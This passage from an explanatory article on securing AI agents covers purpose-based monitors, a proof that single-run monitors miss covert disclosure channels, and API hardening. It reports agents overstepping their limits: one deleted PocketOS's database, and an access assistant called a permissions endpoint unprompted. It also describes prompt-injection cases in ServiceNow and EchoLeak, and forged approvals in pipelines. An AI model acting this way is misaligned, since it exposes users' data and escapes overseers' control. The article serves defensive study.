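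Other proposals put the purpose in the credential. OAuth assumes that a program faithfully represents what its user wants. *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), an IETF draft and not an adopted standard, argues that this assumption fails when an agent invents its own workflow. The draft would tie each token to the user's intent and to a checksum of the agent's instructions, tools and configuration. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) turns the current request into a short-lived certificate that makes some of the agent's tools unavailable. The paper warns that the certificate supports a decision about one action and does not prove that every later use of the returned data fits the purpose. This limit matters for the salary email, where the problem is a later use of the data.

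An action can also help with the task even if no one has authorized it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an agent authorized to send a report to a partner company's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, so sending her the report is within what the user authorized. If a document asks the agent to copy in Bob, doing so would disclose the report to someone the user hasn't approved. Both the directory entry and the request to copy in Bob are relevant to sending the report, so a monitor that checks only whether an action helps with the task could let both through.

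Apelblat's own example of a multi-agent failure has a similar gap. A support ticket asks for an urgent password reset on an administrator's account and gives the account number. One agent copies the number out of the ticket, and another resets the password. Resetting passwords is the second agent's job, so its action fits its purpose, but nothing checks whether the sender owns the account. Purpose checks can therefore add to identity checks but can't replace them.

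### How well a written purpose helps a monitor

The best recent evidence for purpose checks comes from Copty and colleagues at Microsoft. They use a language model to extract a profile of each agent from the company's policies, the agent's role description and its configuration. When these conflict, company policy takes priority over the role description, and the role description over the configuration. They don't use the user's request to build the profile, because the monitor has to judge the request against the profile.

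This design helps with the salary task. The director asked for the summary and the email, so a monitor that compares the agent's actions with her request would find nothing wrong. If the profile included the company's rule on salary data, the monitor could flag the email even though she asked for it.

Copty and colleagues tested whether a profile of an agent helps a model classify requests before the agent acts on them. They built 887 synthetic interactions for 35 agents and sorted them into four classes: legitimate requests, innocent requests outside the agent's job, deliberate attempts to use the agent for something else, and attacks. They then had one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, classify the interactions with different information about the agent. The F1 scores combine the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found.

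| Information about the agent | Average F1 over the four classes | F1 for innocent requests outside the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43% | 2% |
| Original policies and configuration | 45% | 8% |
| Extracted profile | 79% | 76% |

The original documents barely helped, although the profile was extracted from them. Most of the gain came from organising the information. But a model also wrote the interactions, and the same team designed the profiles and the four classes, which probably favours the profile. A manual check of 100 interactions found 98 correctly labelled.

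In another test, monitors read more than 10,000 completed runs of the AgentDojo tasks. The monitor with the profile gave a successful attack a higher suspicion score than a run without one 94.9% of the time. The figure was 90.9% for AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the run with the user's request. At a fixed cut-off, though, 96% of AlignmentCheck's alarms were correct, compared with only 76% of the profile monitor's. Only 97 of the runs contained no attack, so the test is weak evidence of how often either monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

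Copty and colleagues define a run as preserving the agent's purpose if every action in it fits the profile in its context. This definition applies to one run at a time, and Pandey and colleagues find a gap in that approach.

### What a scheduling assistant may reveal

Pandey and colleagues divide what a user has authorized into five parts. A monitor that observes one run can enforce four of them if it has enough information.

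| Part of the policy | What it requires | Can a monitor of one run enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Actions stay within the user's task | Yes |
| Provenance | Outputs do not come from forbidden sources in forbidden ways | Yes, though tracking labelled data causes some false alarms |
| Consent | Disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, one by one and in total | Yes, if it adds them up |
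| Delegation | The agent uses borrowed authority only after a fresh check | Yes |
| Purpose | Disclosures depend only on information that the purpose authorizes | Not without false alarms |

Suppose a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week and lets it share when she is free or busy. She has not agreed to share why she is busy, so revealing the reasons would be a purpose violation.

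If the assistant writes that she has a confidential interview on Tuesday, a monitor can catch the forbidden text. The harder case involves two runs that both send acceptable messages. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, and the same other slot is busy. In run A, the busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In run B, it holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11.

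Both offers are true and useful, and neither message mentions the interview. But, as with the two prepared messages about pay, the choice between them can reveal the secret. The difference could come from a harmless quirk in how the model breaks ties, or it could be a code that an attacker set up with an instruction hidden in a meeting invitation.

### The purpose condition

In words, the condition is that two runs with the same public inputs and the same authorized context must disclose the same thing. As a formula:

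```
For every two runs t and t′ of the agent:

if    low(t) = low(t′)
and   D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′))
then  α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))
```

Here low(t) is the public input to run t, including the request and the declared purpose, and hi(t) is the sensitive context the agent may read, in this case the full calendar. The function D reduces that context to the part the purpose authorizes, so D(hi(t)) is the calendar with only free and busy times. The output obs(t) is what the agent sends out, and α keeps only the features that matter to the policy. For the assistant, these are the slots offered, any reason or label attached, the level of detail and the recipient. α ignores differences in phrasing.

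Runs A and B have the same request and the same free and busy times, so both "if" lines hold. The assistant offers slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the other, so the last line fails. The request and the authorized context can't explain the difference, so the only remaining explanation is the reason the slot is busy.

Pandey and colleagues found pairs like this with AL-SYNTH, a program that uses a logic solver and no language model. It gives two copies of a modelled agent the same public inputs and authorized context, then searches for the shortest pair of permitted runs in which the copies disclose different information. On small models, its results matched those of an exhaustive search.

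### Why every single run passes

If we apply the condition to run B alone, we can only compare run B with itself. The public input, authorized context and disclosure are then identical, so the condition holds. The same is true of any single run, whatever the agent sent.

A monitor that judges one run at a time raises a false alarm when it flags a run that satisfies the condition. Every run taken alone satisfies the condition, so a monitor that never raises false alarms must approve every run, including A and B, and detects no purpose violations. Any single-run monitor that does catch a violation must also raise a false alarm. Replacing the monitor's model with a more capable one does not change this, because the proof does not depend on how the monitor decides.

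Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is older than AI agents. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied conditions that can be tested only by comparing runs. The paper's contribution is to show which part of an agent's policy is a condition of this kind, and when.

The proof holds only if the purpose leaves the agent some freedom in what it discloses. If the user's rule were "offer the earliest free slot", slot 10 would be the only correct answer in both runs, and a monitor could catch the violation from run B alone. Companies can write exact rules like this for simple tasks. But an assistant that must always offer the earliest slot can't take anyone's preferences into account.

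"False alarm" has a stricter meaning here than in everyday use. Suppose the model wrote in its reasoning that it was avoiding slot 10 because of the interview. Flagging that run would be useful, but the flag would formally still be a false alarm, because a single run does not establish that the assistant would have offered a different slot without the interview. The theorem therefore allows monitors that sometimes catch these leaks from suggestive evidence, but they can't do so without sometimes flagging compliant runs. Anthropic's experiments with its own models also show that a model's stated reasons can be misleading.

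Real agents add randomness. A language model may offer slot 10 on one attempt and slot 11 on the next with exactly the same calendar, so a difference between two runs no longer proves a leak. To look for one, an auditor has to compare how often the agent offers each slot under each version of the calendar. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle the question with certainty for every possible agent, so this comparison gives only statistical evidence.

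### Nine models as judges

Pandey and colleagues tested the argument by having nine models judge the scheduling runs. Eight were hosted, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one was an open-weights model on a local machine. Ten scenarios varied the slots, the hidden reason, the wording of the task and the order of the runs. Each model judged every scenario three times, for 30 trials per test.

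| What the model judged | Trials in which it objected |
| --- | --- |
| The leaking pair, one step at a time | 0 of 30 for eight models, 3 of 30 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| A harmless pair that offered the same slot, one step at a time | 0 of 30 for seven models, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| A step that forwarded material to an outsider on an injected instruction | 30 of 30 for all nine |
| Both leaking runs together | 30 of 30 for eight models, 17 of 30 for Llama-4-Maverick |

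All nine models blocked the obvious violation every time, so they were not simply lenient. Kimi-K2.6 objected to the leaking pair three times, which is close to its rate on harmless steps, so those objections look like general caution. When the same models were shown both runs together, they nearly always found the problem.

The step-by-step result follows from the proof, because a judge with one run had no evidence of the leak. The result for both runs together is more informative, but it is a best case. Somebody had already prepared two runs that matched in everything except the hidden reason, and finding such a match is most of the work. The reported results also don't include how often the models objected to a harmless pair when they had both runs, so we don't know how many false alarms this kind of auditing would cause.

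The researchers also rebuilt the scheduling task in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They added a guard that checked tool permissions, purpose labels, data origin and user consent at each step. It allowed all three steps in both runs. Pandey and colleagues stress that any guard that judges steps separately would do the same, so this is not a flaw in LangGraph.

### A failure that adding up can catch

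Another of their experiments concerns consent. In a calendar task, each disclosure is acceptable by itself, but the total can exceed what the user agreed to, as with the support agent that issues 200 refunds of $50. A monitor of one run can enforce consent if it keeps a running total, because all the evidence is in that run.

Pandey and colleagues ran the open-weights model Qwen3-30B on this task 60 times in each setup. The agent disclosed too much in 22 runs with no guard and in 20 runs with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, a difference that chance could easily explain. It never disclosed too much with a guard that added up the disclosures and refused any that would exceed the limit.

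That guard also blocked none of the 60 harmless runs in either of two comparison tests. With samples of that size, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%.

The purpose guard's failure is a problem for intent-based security because the agent stayed on task. Its job was to share availability, and every disclosure served that job. Apelblat's advice to turn a purpose into concrete limits works here only if someone includes a limit on total disclosures. The guard that added up disclosures succeeded because the researchers had set that limit in advance, and they present the result as evidence that the guard works as designed, not as a separate discovery.

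A second model, Gemma-4, never disclosed too much, with or without a guard. So although the weakness in the checks is the same for every model, the harm it causes depends on which model a company uses.

### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6

Pandey and colleagues tested whether agents leak in this way, since a proof that monitors can miss a leak does not establish that agents do. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on matched pairs of calendars with the same free and busy times but different hidden reasons. They fixed their method in advance and required the agent to share availability in most runs, so that it could not produce a clean result by refusing to answer.

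The agent leaked nothing in 80 trials. If its true leak rate were 3.7% per trial, it would get through 80 trials without a leak only 5% of the time, so 3.7% is a reasonable upper limit. The agent also refused all ten attempts to make it forward material to an unintended recipient, and stayed within a narrow permission to share in ten more trials. Ten trials without a failure are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

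In their first analysis of the scheduling trials, the researchers found what looked like a leak. The signal was statistically significant and stayed stable when they reran the analysis with different random seeds. But when they read the raw messages, they found that the agent had offered identical slots under both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to occur more often in one set of messages. This is why α matters in the formula. An auditor who measures the wrong feature of a message can find a leak that does not exist, and could presumably miss a real one.

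Pandey and colleagues conclude that the safety in this test came from the model, and that no monitor that watches single runs could have certified it. A company that changes its model would have to repeat the audit, and newer models have already replaced Sonnet 4.6. A clean result on a made-up calendar is also weak evidence about an agent that handles a company's email, contracts and customer records together.

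The paper's tasks are all synthetic, and its symbolic models are far simpler than a real deployment. This limits what the experiments show about frequency, but it doesn't weaken the proof, which makes no assumptions about particular APIs.

The paper's survey of existing guardrails is limited in a different way because Pandey and colleagues did not run the six systems, which include Fides and CaMeL. They assumed each could observe as much as its published design allows, then worked out which of eight kinds of failure it could detect. Fides and SAFEFLOW, another information-flow system, covered seven, and all six missed the relational purpose violation in the scheduling example. Running the software might reveal bugs that lower these scores, but no system could detect that violation without comparing runs or accepting false alarms.

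### What a company can do instead

The simplest response is to accept false alarms. Once the assistant has read why its user is busy, the software could block every message it tries to send or pass each one to a person. This stops the leak, but it also stops nearly every meeting proposal, because the assistant normally reads the whole calendar before suggesting a time. ChainCaps' context budget has the same effect on the canteen menu. These false alarms are tolerable when an agent rarely reads sensitive material and rarely sends anything afterwards.

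A company can also audit its agent offline, as Pandey and colleagues did with Sonnet 4.6. It would prepare pairs of made-up calendars, run the agent many times on each calendar and compare the results. This needs no change to the live system, but it can't stop a particular leak, and the company has to repeat it after every significant change to the model or its instructions. Lowering the upper limit on the leak rate from 3.7% to 1% would take about 300 trials without a leak.

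Auditors first need to know how much the agent's answers vary when nothing relevant has changed. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) applies the same two-run reasoning to security tests. It considers running a test case twice with the same agent, attack and defence, changing only the hash seed, an arbitrary internal setting. If the verdict changes, neither the attack nor the defence can explain it. Auditors can do the same with the scheduling assistant by running it repeatedly on one unchanged calendar before comparing its answers across calendars.

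Comparing runs while the agent works would catch some leaks before the message goes out. The software could run the assistant on the real calendar and on a copy with the reasons altered, and hold the message if the two offers differ. This roughly doubles the number of model calls, and the software will hold some harmless messages because the offers differ by chance. Longer tasks are harder to check because the second run must not send real emails or make real payments, so the company has to simulate every tool with an outside effect.

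The remaining option prevents the leak instead of detecting it. The company gives the model that writes the message only the authorized view, in this case the free and busy times. The model never learns about the interview, so its offer can't depend on it. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes AirGapAgent, which similarly limits the private data supplied to an agent's conversation. The method depends on someone defining the authorized view correctly, and Pandey and colleagues note that it requires an extra run and loses whatever help the hidden information would have provided. For example, an assistant that doesn't know why its user is busy can't suggest moving an unimportant lunch to make room for the meeting.

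The director's summary would be harder to handle this way than the calendar. Someone would have to decide what people on the mailing list may learn about pay, perhaps only the salary bands the company already publishes, and prepare that version before the agent starts. The authorized view of a calendar is always the same, so the calendar service could provide an API call that returns only free and busy times, and the assistant would never need access to the rest.

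## The case for safer APIs and fewer connections

A calendar API that returns only free and busy times doesn't reveal why someone is busy, whatever the assistant's model does next. Some developers would secure every service this way. They would ignore how the agent reasons, assume that a caller may send any request, and enforce the limits in the service that receives it.

The main advantage of securing the API itself is that it receives every call, whether from the company's own agent, an attacker with a leaked secret or a nightly job. A proxy works only on the calls that pass through it, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database called Railway's API directly. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about APIs, argues that the work of securing APIs "is not glamorous and it is not new". Companies could leave gaps in their APIs because nobody would try every record number by hand, but an agent will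 try them all.

### One record, with only the fields the caller needs

Many APIs check what kind of operation a caller may perform but not whether the caller may perform it on a particular record. Understanding Data's *The Same Endpoint Now Has Three Callers* gives the example of a customer whose invoice is at /invoices/123. If the customer asks for /invoices/124 and the server only looks up the number, it returns someone else's invoice. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software risks, put this flaw first in its 2023 list for APIs. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* recommends checking permission on every request that reaches the database and using random identifiers, which a caller can't guess. An agent can still find an identifier in an email or a log, so random identifiers don't replace the permission check.

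A customer can get around this check, like the intern with the salary file, if the support agent uses its own account and that account is allowed to read every invoice. The API can therefore authorize access to each record properly only if the token identifies the customer.

Rapid7 (2023), a security company, describes a similar flaw in which an API exposes fields of a record that the caller should not read or change. A support page might show only a customer's name while the API behind it also returns a home address and date of birth, so an agent calling the API gets all three. The response then stays in the agent's context on later turns, as Gaikwad (2026) points out in *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents*, an individual's draft and not an IETF standard. A hidden instruction that arrives ten steps later can still cause the agent to use the address.

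Gaikwad suggests letting callers choose between "concise" and "detailed" responses. This saves space, but the agent picks the setting, so the server still has to withhold any field the caller isn't entitled to. For the salary task, a payroll service could offer an operation that returns only the average pay for each grade. An agent limited to that operation couldn't leak anyone's salary, though it could still reveal that the company pays its engineers below market rates.

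### Reads, writes and repeated requests

Gaikwad treats writes with extra care because an agent that is only exploring may call an operation that changes something. Separate read and write permissions remove that risk while the agent explores. Twilio's *Restricted API Keys, Conversations (classic) permissions* (2026) describes a key that can read customer conversations but can't delete users or roles.

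Rate limits cap how many requests a caller may send in a given time. Developers usually set them for people, who pause to read and type. The engineer's blog tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent that sends 500 requests in ten seconds and then nothing for five minutes. A limit of 100 requests a minute would refuse most of them, although the agent's average is within the limit. A generous limit, on the other hand, can let too much through. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation, customers on its Pro plan may send 50 requests a second and 10,000 an hour, so a runaway agent could use up an hour's allowance in 200 seconds. A cap on money paid, records read or items deleted limits harm more directly than a cap on requests, and would also catch a support agent that gives away $10,000 in $50 refunds.

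Agents also repeat requests more often than people do. Suppose an agent asks for a refund, the billing service pays it, and the connection fails before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the refund went through, so it tries again and the customer gets two refunds. An idempotency key prevents this. The agent attaches a unique key to the request, and the service stores the key with the result. If the agent retries with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again.

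This works only if the retry uses the same key. If the model writes a new key each time, the service will treat the retry as a new refund, so the software around the model should create one key for each intended payment. Railway warns developers in its documentation not to assume that a write happens exactly once. Most Railway operations name the resource they act on, so repeating one usually has no further effect.

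### Undo, and confirmation by a person

A service can also delay a deletion so that the owner has time to cancel it. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command shell built around a language model, proposes extending this idea to other calls. Developers would write an "undo" routine for each API operation, and every response would include the deadline for using it. A service that calls others would return the earliest of their deadlines. If an agent booked a trip with a flight it could cancel for two hours and a hotel it could cancel for two days, it would have two hours to undo the whole booking.

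The researchers accept that some operations have no undo, and that a cloud provider might reverse an action without refunding its cost. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a security design for agents that saves enough of a system's state before a destructive action to restore it afterwards. The paper acknowledges that this may not work for sent emails, published messages and calls to other companies' services, and recommends requiring a person's approval for irreversible actions outside the system.

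The approval has to be something the agent can't produce. Crane, PocketOS's founder, suggested making the caller type the name of the volume, or sending an approval request by text message or email. But an agent can type a volume's name, and it can answer the email if it has access to the user's inbox. A passkey on the person's phone is much safer.

### Which controls would have saved PocketOS's database

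| Control | Effect on the Railway deletion |
| --- | --- |
| Authorization for each record | None, because the token covered everything in the account |
| Fewer fields in responses | Unclear, since neither Crane nor Railway explains how the agent got the volume's identifier |
| A key for domain changes only | The API would have refused the deletion |
| A rate limit | None, because the agent made one deletion call |
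| An idempotency key | None, because one call was enough |
| Delayed deletion | PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion |
| Confirmation by a person | The volume would have stayed until someone approved |

Two of these controls already existed at Railway, but not for API tokens. Railway's *Changelog #0037* (2021) announced that users who turned on two-factor authentication would have to verify themselves before any destructive action. In January 2026, Railway began letting administrators of Pro workspaces require two-factor authentication for every member, according to its *Enforce 2FA, CLI command structure, Singapore Buckets* (2026). But the agent's API call in April needed only a valid token, and the 48-hour delay on deletions applied only in the dashboard. One practical reason to exempt tokens from the two-factor rule is that release scripts run with nobody present to confirm an action.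 A delay doesn't require a person, so it could have covered tokens from the start.

Railway extended the delay to the API within about a week, and Abdelwahab, who wrote its post-mortem, says the company now also delays the deletion of backups. If these delays had been in place in April, the agent's call would still have succeeded, but PocketOS could have undone it. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. The delay wouldn't help if nobody noticed the damage for a week. It also wouldn't help if an agent with the database's password erased the records inside it, because that command doesn't go through Railway's API.

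Railway has changed its tokens less. In November 2026 its documentation still described an account token that could do anything its owner could. A Railway guide from October 2026 recommends account tokens only for personal scripts on the developer's own machine. Developers run coding agents on the same machines, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) says the agent found PocketOS's token on one of them. The October guide also describes an Editor role that lets people deploy software but not delete services. It lists no equivalent restriction for account, workspace or project tokens.

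Abdelwahab prefers agents to use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk and offers a fixed set of tools. An agent connected to the server could still find an old token in a file and call the API directly, so his claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. He also writes that "none of this is finished".

### One request for one dashboard

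In the November 2026 Biometric Update article *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a test of an assistant that employees could ask to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds the assistant skipped the request form and called the endpoint that changes permissions. Nobody had told it to, and there was no attacker. Vuppala doesn't say whether that first attempt succeeded.

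He explains the redesign through a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks for view access to a dashboard about a customer called Acme. The workflow takes her identity from her sign-in, and the assistant searches a catalogue that lists only the dashboards she is allowed to know about. A policy check confirms that she works on Acme and may request view access. The assistant then shows her exactly what it will submit.

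When Emily confirms, the workflow records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access. The permission expires if the assistant doesn't use it. From then on, the services respond to the assistant like this:

| What the assistant tries | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Submitting the confirmed request | The request system accepts it once and returns a tracking number |
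| Sending it again after a timeout | The system returns the same tracking number and creates no second request |
| Requesting another dashboard, or more than viewing access | Emily has to confirm again |
| Granting the access itself | The application refuses and records the attempt |
| Checking whether Emily can open the dashboard | The application answers |

The assistant's connection can check access but not change it. A separate provisioning service makes the change, using a credential that the assistant never sees. The service reads the approved account, dashboard and access level from the workflow's record, not from anything the assistant writes, so the assistant can't alter the request after approval. It also checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard.

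Vuppala recommends three test runs before release. One follows the approval path, one has the assistant try to grant access directly, and one simulates a timeout after the system has saved the request. He reports no results from them, so the evidence is one incident and a detailed design. The design is convincing because the refusal doesn't depend on whether a tight deadline, a hidden instruction or something else led the assistant to make the call.

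This control also depends on identity, because the application can refuse the assistant only if it can tell the assistant from an administrator. If both used the same administrator account, the application would make the change. The design also covers only one job. A developer had to know in advance that employees would ask for access to dashboards, and every other job needs its own workflow.

### How much use an agent loses with each connection

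A company can also reduce what an agent can combine by connecting it to fewer systems. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer support system. An instruction planted in any of the five can make the agent take data from the others. The paper adds that someone without technical training may not realise this when adding a connection.

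An agent's exposure grows faster than its number of connections. If every connected system can hold both private data and planted instructions, an agent with n connections has n(n − 1) routes from an instruction in one system to data in another. Five systems give 20 routes and ten give 90. Disconnecting one of the five leaves 12 routes, so cutting 20% of the connections removes 40% of the routes.

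Fewer tools can also make an agent work better. Gaikwad cites measurements in which agents became much worse at choosing the right operation as the number of operations grew into the hundreds. A malicious provider can also word its tool's description so that the agent picks that tool over another provider's.

Okta, which sells authorization products, counters that restricting an agent to one system makes it "safe but useless". In its example, an account manager takes 28 steps across five applications to update customer records, combine spreadsheets, check calendars and draft follow-ups. An agent can do the same work from one prompt because it has access to all five. Okta also argues that people adopted OpenClaw, the personal assistant that deleted a researcher's emails, because of its broad access.

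Okta supports its argument with 10,000 simulated attack runs on several types of agent. It published a chart and called the trade-off between usefulness and exposure "brutal". The accompanying text doesn't name the models, tasks or attacks, and it doesn't give success rates or explain how Okta measured usefulness. Okta also claims that an exploit that works once against an agent works every time. In ChainFuzzer's tests, most unaltered harmful inputs had no effect, so the success rate assumed in the simulation could greatly affect its results.

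The direction of the result is plausible even without these details. Companies need to know how much work they would lose by cutting an agent's connections from five to three, and the published simulation doesn't show this. Okta concludes that companies should keep the connections and authorize each action according to the task, and it sells products that do this.

Vuppala's assistant does a useful job with very little access, so the claim that a one-system agent is useless is an exaggeration. Many companies would be content with several such agents. But a one-system agent isn't necessarily safe. An email account alone contains private messages, text from strangers and a way to send data out. In the EchoLeak vulnerability, which Microsoft patched in June 2025, a stranger's email contained hidden instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot could then take data from the user's OneDrive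 and SharePoint files and send it out through trusted Microsoft domains, without the user clicking anything. A customer might have counted all of this as one connection to one supplier, so counting connections is less useful than checking whether an agent has private data, outside text and a way to send data out at the same time.

### Small, reversible and permitted

Suppose the personnel director asks an agent for a staffing plan. The agent reads ten payroll records, adds a note about them to an online planning board, and repeats this 20 times over a day. The director is authorized to open every record, and the agent returns only the fields the plan needs. The agent is allowed to edit the board and stays far below any rate limit. Anyone on the team can delete a note, so no single write seems serious enough to need confirmation. But contractors can also open the board, which now contains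 pay details for 200 people.

Deleting the notes restores the board, but the contractors may already have read or copied them. Delays and undo routines work well against destruction because the owner can get the data back, but they work badly against disclosure because the owner never lost the data.

The payroll service can't check where the records will go, and the board's service can't check where the text came from. Okta's *What CISOs need to know about AI agent runtime security* similarly warns that an agent can do significant damage by combining actions that are all within its scope. A daily cap of 100 payroll records would halve the leak but also stop the agent from finishing a legitimate plan for 200 people. Disconnecting the agent from the board would prevent the leak, but someone would then have to copy the finished plan to the board by hand.

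## Whether a chain can be followed through other agents and other companies

Token exchange keeps the director's name on a call only if every agent along the way requests its token properly. A data budget works only if every call passes through the same proxy. A company can meet both conditions inside one host. Meeting them is harder when an agent hands work to another agent, and harder still when the work goes to another company's agent or service.

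### When one agent asks another

Suppose the office agent has no permission to open the salary spreadsheet, but a personnel agent elsewhere in the company does. The office agent asks it what the company pays senior engineers on average. The personnel agent opens the spreadsheet under its own account, which the file service correctly allows, then works out the figure and replies. An administrator who later looked up the office agent's permissions would find them unchanged, even though the agent now has the figure.

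The personnel agent is a confused deputy, although nobody attacked it. The office agent's model may have looked for another way to finish its task, much as the agent in *Permitted but Unauthorized* exceeded its delegated job without an adversary. Token exchange doesn't help if the agents send each other only text, because the personnel agent then has no token from the director to exchange, and a claim in the message that the director approved the request is not a credential.

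*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* treats a message to another agent as an action, just like a tool call. It defines privilege escalation as an agent taking any action outside the smallest set that the user's request requires. If the director's task did not need the average salary, the violation happens when the office agent asks for it, before the personnel agent opens anything. This definition puts the fault in a sensible place, but it is hard to enforce because, as the paper acknowledges, the smallest set is often unknown in advance.

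Data limits are hard to apply to the reply. Under ChainCaps, a value gets the budget of its source. A proxy that monitors only the office agent would record the personnel agent as the source, not the spreadsheet. The company could set a budget for everything the personnel agent returns, but it would have to be as tight as the budget of the most sensitive file that agent can open. The office agent then couldn't email anyone the personnel agent's reply about public holiday dates.

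### Agents that recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can call on each other even if nobody has placed them in a shared workflow. AppOmni, which sells security products for business software, describes how Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research, exploited this.

Three settings made it possible, and all were on by default:

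- The language model behind the agents has to support discovery, and both models that customers could choose did.
- Agents have to be in the same team, and ServiceNow automatically groups agents that a company deploys to the same chat assistant.
- Agents have to be discoverable, and ServiceNow marks them as discoverable when the company publishes them.

When an agent can't finish a task alone, a background component called the Orchestrator searches its team for a suitable agent to help. AppOmni says most users, and even administrators, don't realise this component exists.

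Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and summarises support tickets. The other can read, create and update many kinds of record, including tickets. He also created a user with few privileges, who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket. In its description, he instructed any agent that read it to copy the description of a second, confidential ticket into the first before doing its job, and to find other agents to help if it could not do so itself.

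When the administrator ran the summarising agent on the low-privileged user's ticket, the agents copied the confidential text into the ticket, where that user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where the company had set up email, to send the contents of records outside the company.

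Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the person who started the interaction, unless the company configures them differently. The administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket and edit the other one, so the access checks passed. Recording the delegation in a token would not have changed this, because the record would have been accurate.

A limit on the data would have worked better. If the confidential text carried a list of people who may read it, ServiceNow could refuse to write it into a ticket that anyone else can open. ServiceNow is well placed to enforce this rule because it runs both agents and stores both tickets.

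According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security team confirmed the agents had behaved as intended and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Costello also called it "expected behavior" under the default settings (The Hacker News, 2025). The disagreement is over whether customers should have to find and change those settings themselves. Customers can't evaluate a grouping they don't know about, so Costello's complaint about the defaults is fair even though the software worked as designed.

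AppOmni has a commercial interest in the finding. On 19 November 2025 it announced a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents for this kind of attack (AppOmni, 2025), and Costello's article promotes that product. The article reports tests, not attacks on real companies. But ServiceNow's customers can check the result, since the tests used ready-made agents.

AppOmni advises customers to require a person's confirmation each time a tool changes records or sends email, and to split agents into small teams that each do one job. Confirmation would stop the attack if the administrator noticed that a request to summarise a ticket had led to a request to edit it. Smaller teams would not prevent the attack, but they reduce the number of agents that a hijacked one can recruit.

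### More agents with the same authority

Splitting a job among several agents limits the damage only if each agent can do less than a single agent doing the whole job could. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how much authority new agents receive in three coding tools: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials, and worked out who could cause each one.

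A participant scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one other participant, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. Its authority is the average over all 599 outcomes. In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, the main agent could bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval:

```
(318 × 1 + 279 × 1/2) / 599 = 0.764
```

When the main Codex agent starts another agent, both score 0.764 and can do the same things with the same approvals. In OpenCode, the main agent and four kinds of helper all score 0.896, including a helper meant only for exploring code. Gemini CLI's helpers vary more. One, a general-purpose helper, matches the main agent in every mode that allows shell commands. Another can only read files and scores at most 0.115, and a third, which answers questions about Gemini CLI, scores 0.

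These scores measure what particular versions of the tools allow, not how often an agent would misuse its authority. They are still a reason not to treat the use of several agents as a safeguard. If the office agent starts a copy of itself to read the benchmarks page, a hidden instruction on that page reaches an agent that can also read the salary file and send email.

### A forged approval in a four-agent pipeline

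Some designs divide authority by having one agent approve an action before another carries it out. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the approving agent fails.

Their pipeline has four parts. The Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task along in a fixed order. The Researcher gathers documents, the Validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and the Executor carries it out on a test database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and Validator both used a Gemma 4 model. The researchers wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds, for 180 trials per main condition.

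The Executor could apply two checks. The first requires a signed token that is valid for a single task and works only once. In the second, separate code looks up whether the policy permits the action on that resource, without reading anything the agents wrote.

One attack replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals and, because it held the signing key, could also make valid tokens. In the other, the Researcher retrieved a document that falsely claimed somebody had already approved the action, and the real Validator had to judge the task.

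| Attack | Checks at the Executor | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced Validator | None | 100% | 0% |
| Replaced Validator | Token and policy | 0% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | None | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | Token and policy | 0% | 49.1% |

The false approval in a document never led to an unsafe action, even without the checks, because the Validator treated it as suspicious. As a result, the Validator also blocked about half of the safe tasks. It blocked 59.3% of them without the checks and 49.1% with them, but the checks did not cause this drop, because they can only hold back an action that the Validator has approved. Safin and colleagues attribute the drop to variation in the model's judgement, and the ranges for the two figures overlap. They acknowledge that the false claim was conspicuous, so a subtler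 one might get through.

The researchers then repeated the attack on the Validator with one check at a time, using a single seed. The signed token alone did no better than no check at all, and the policy check alone did as well as both together. The token could not help in this set-up because the attacker held the key, so the Executor could not tell a forged approval from a real one. A valid signature shows that a holder of the key made the approval, but not that the policy permits the action.

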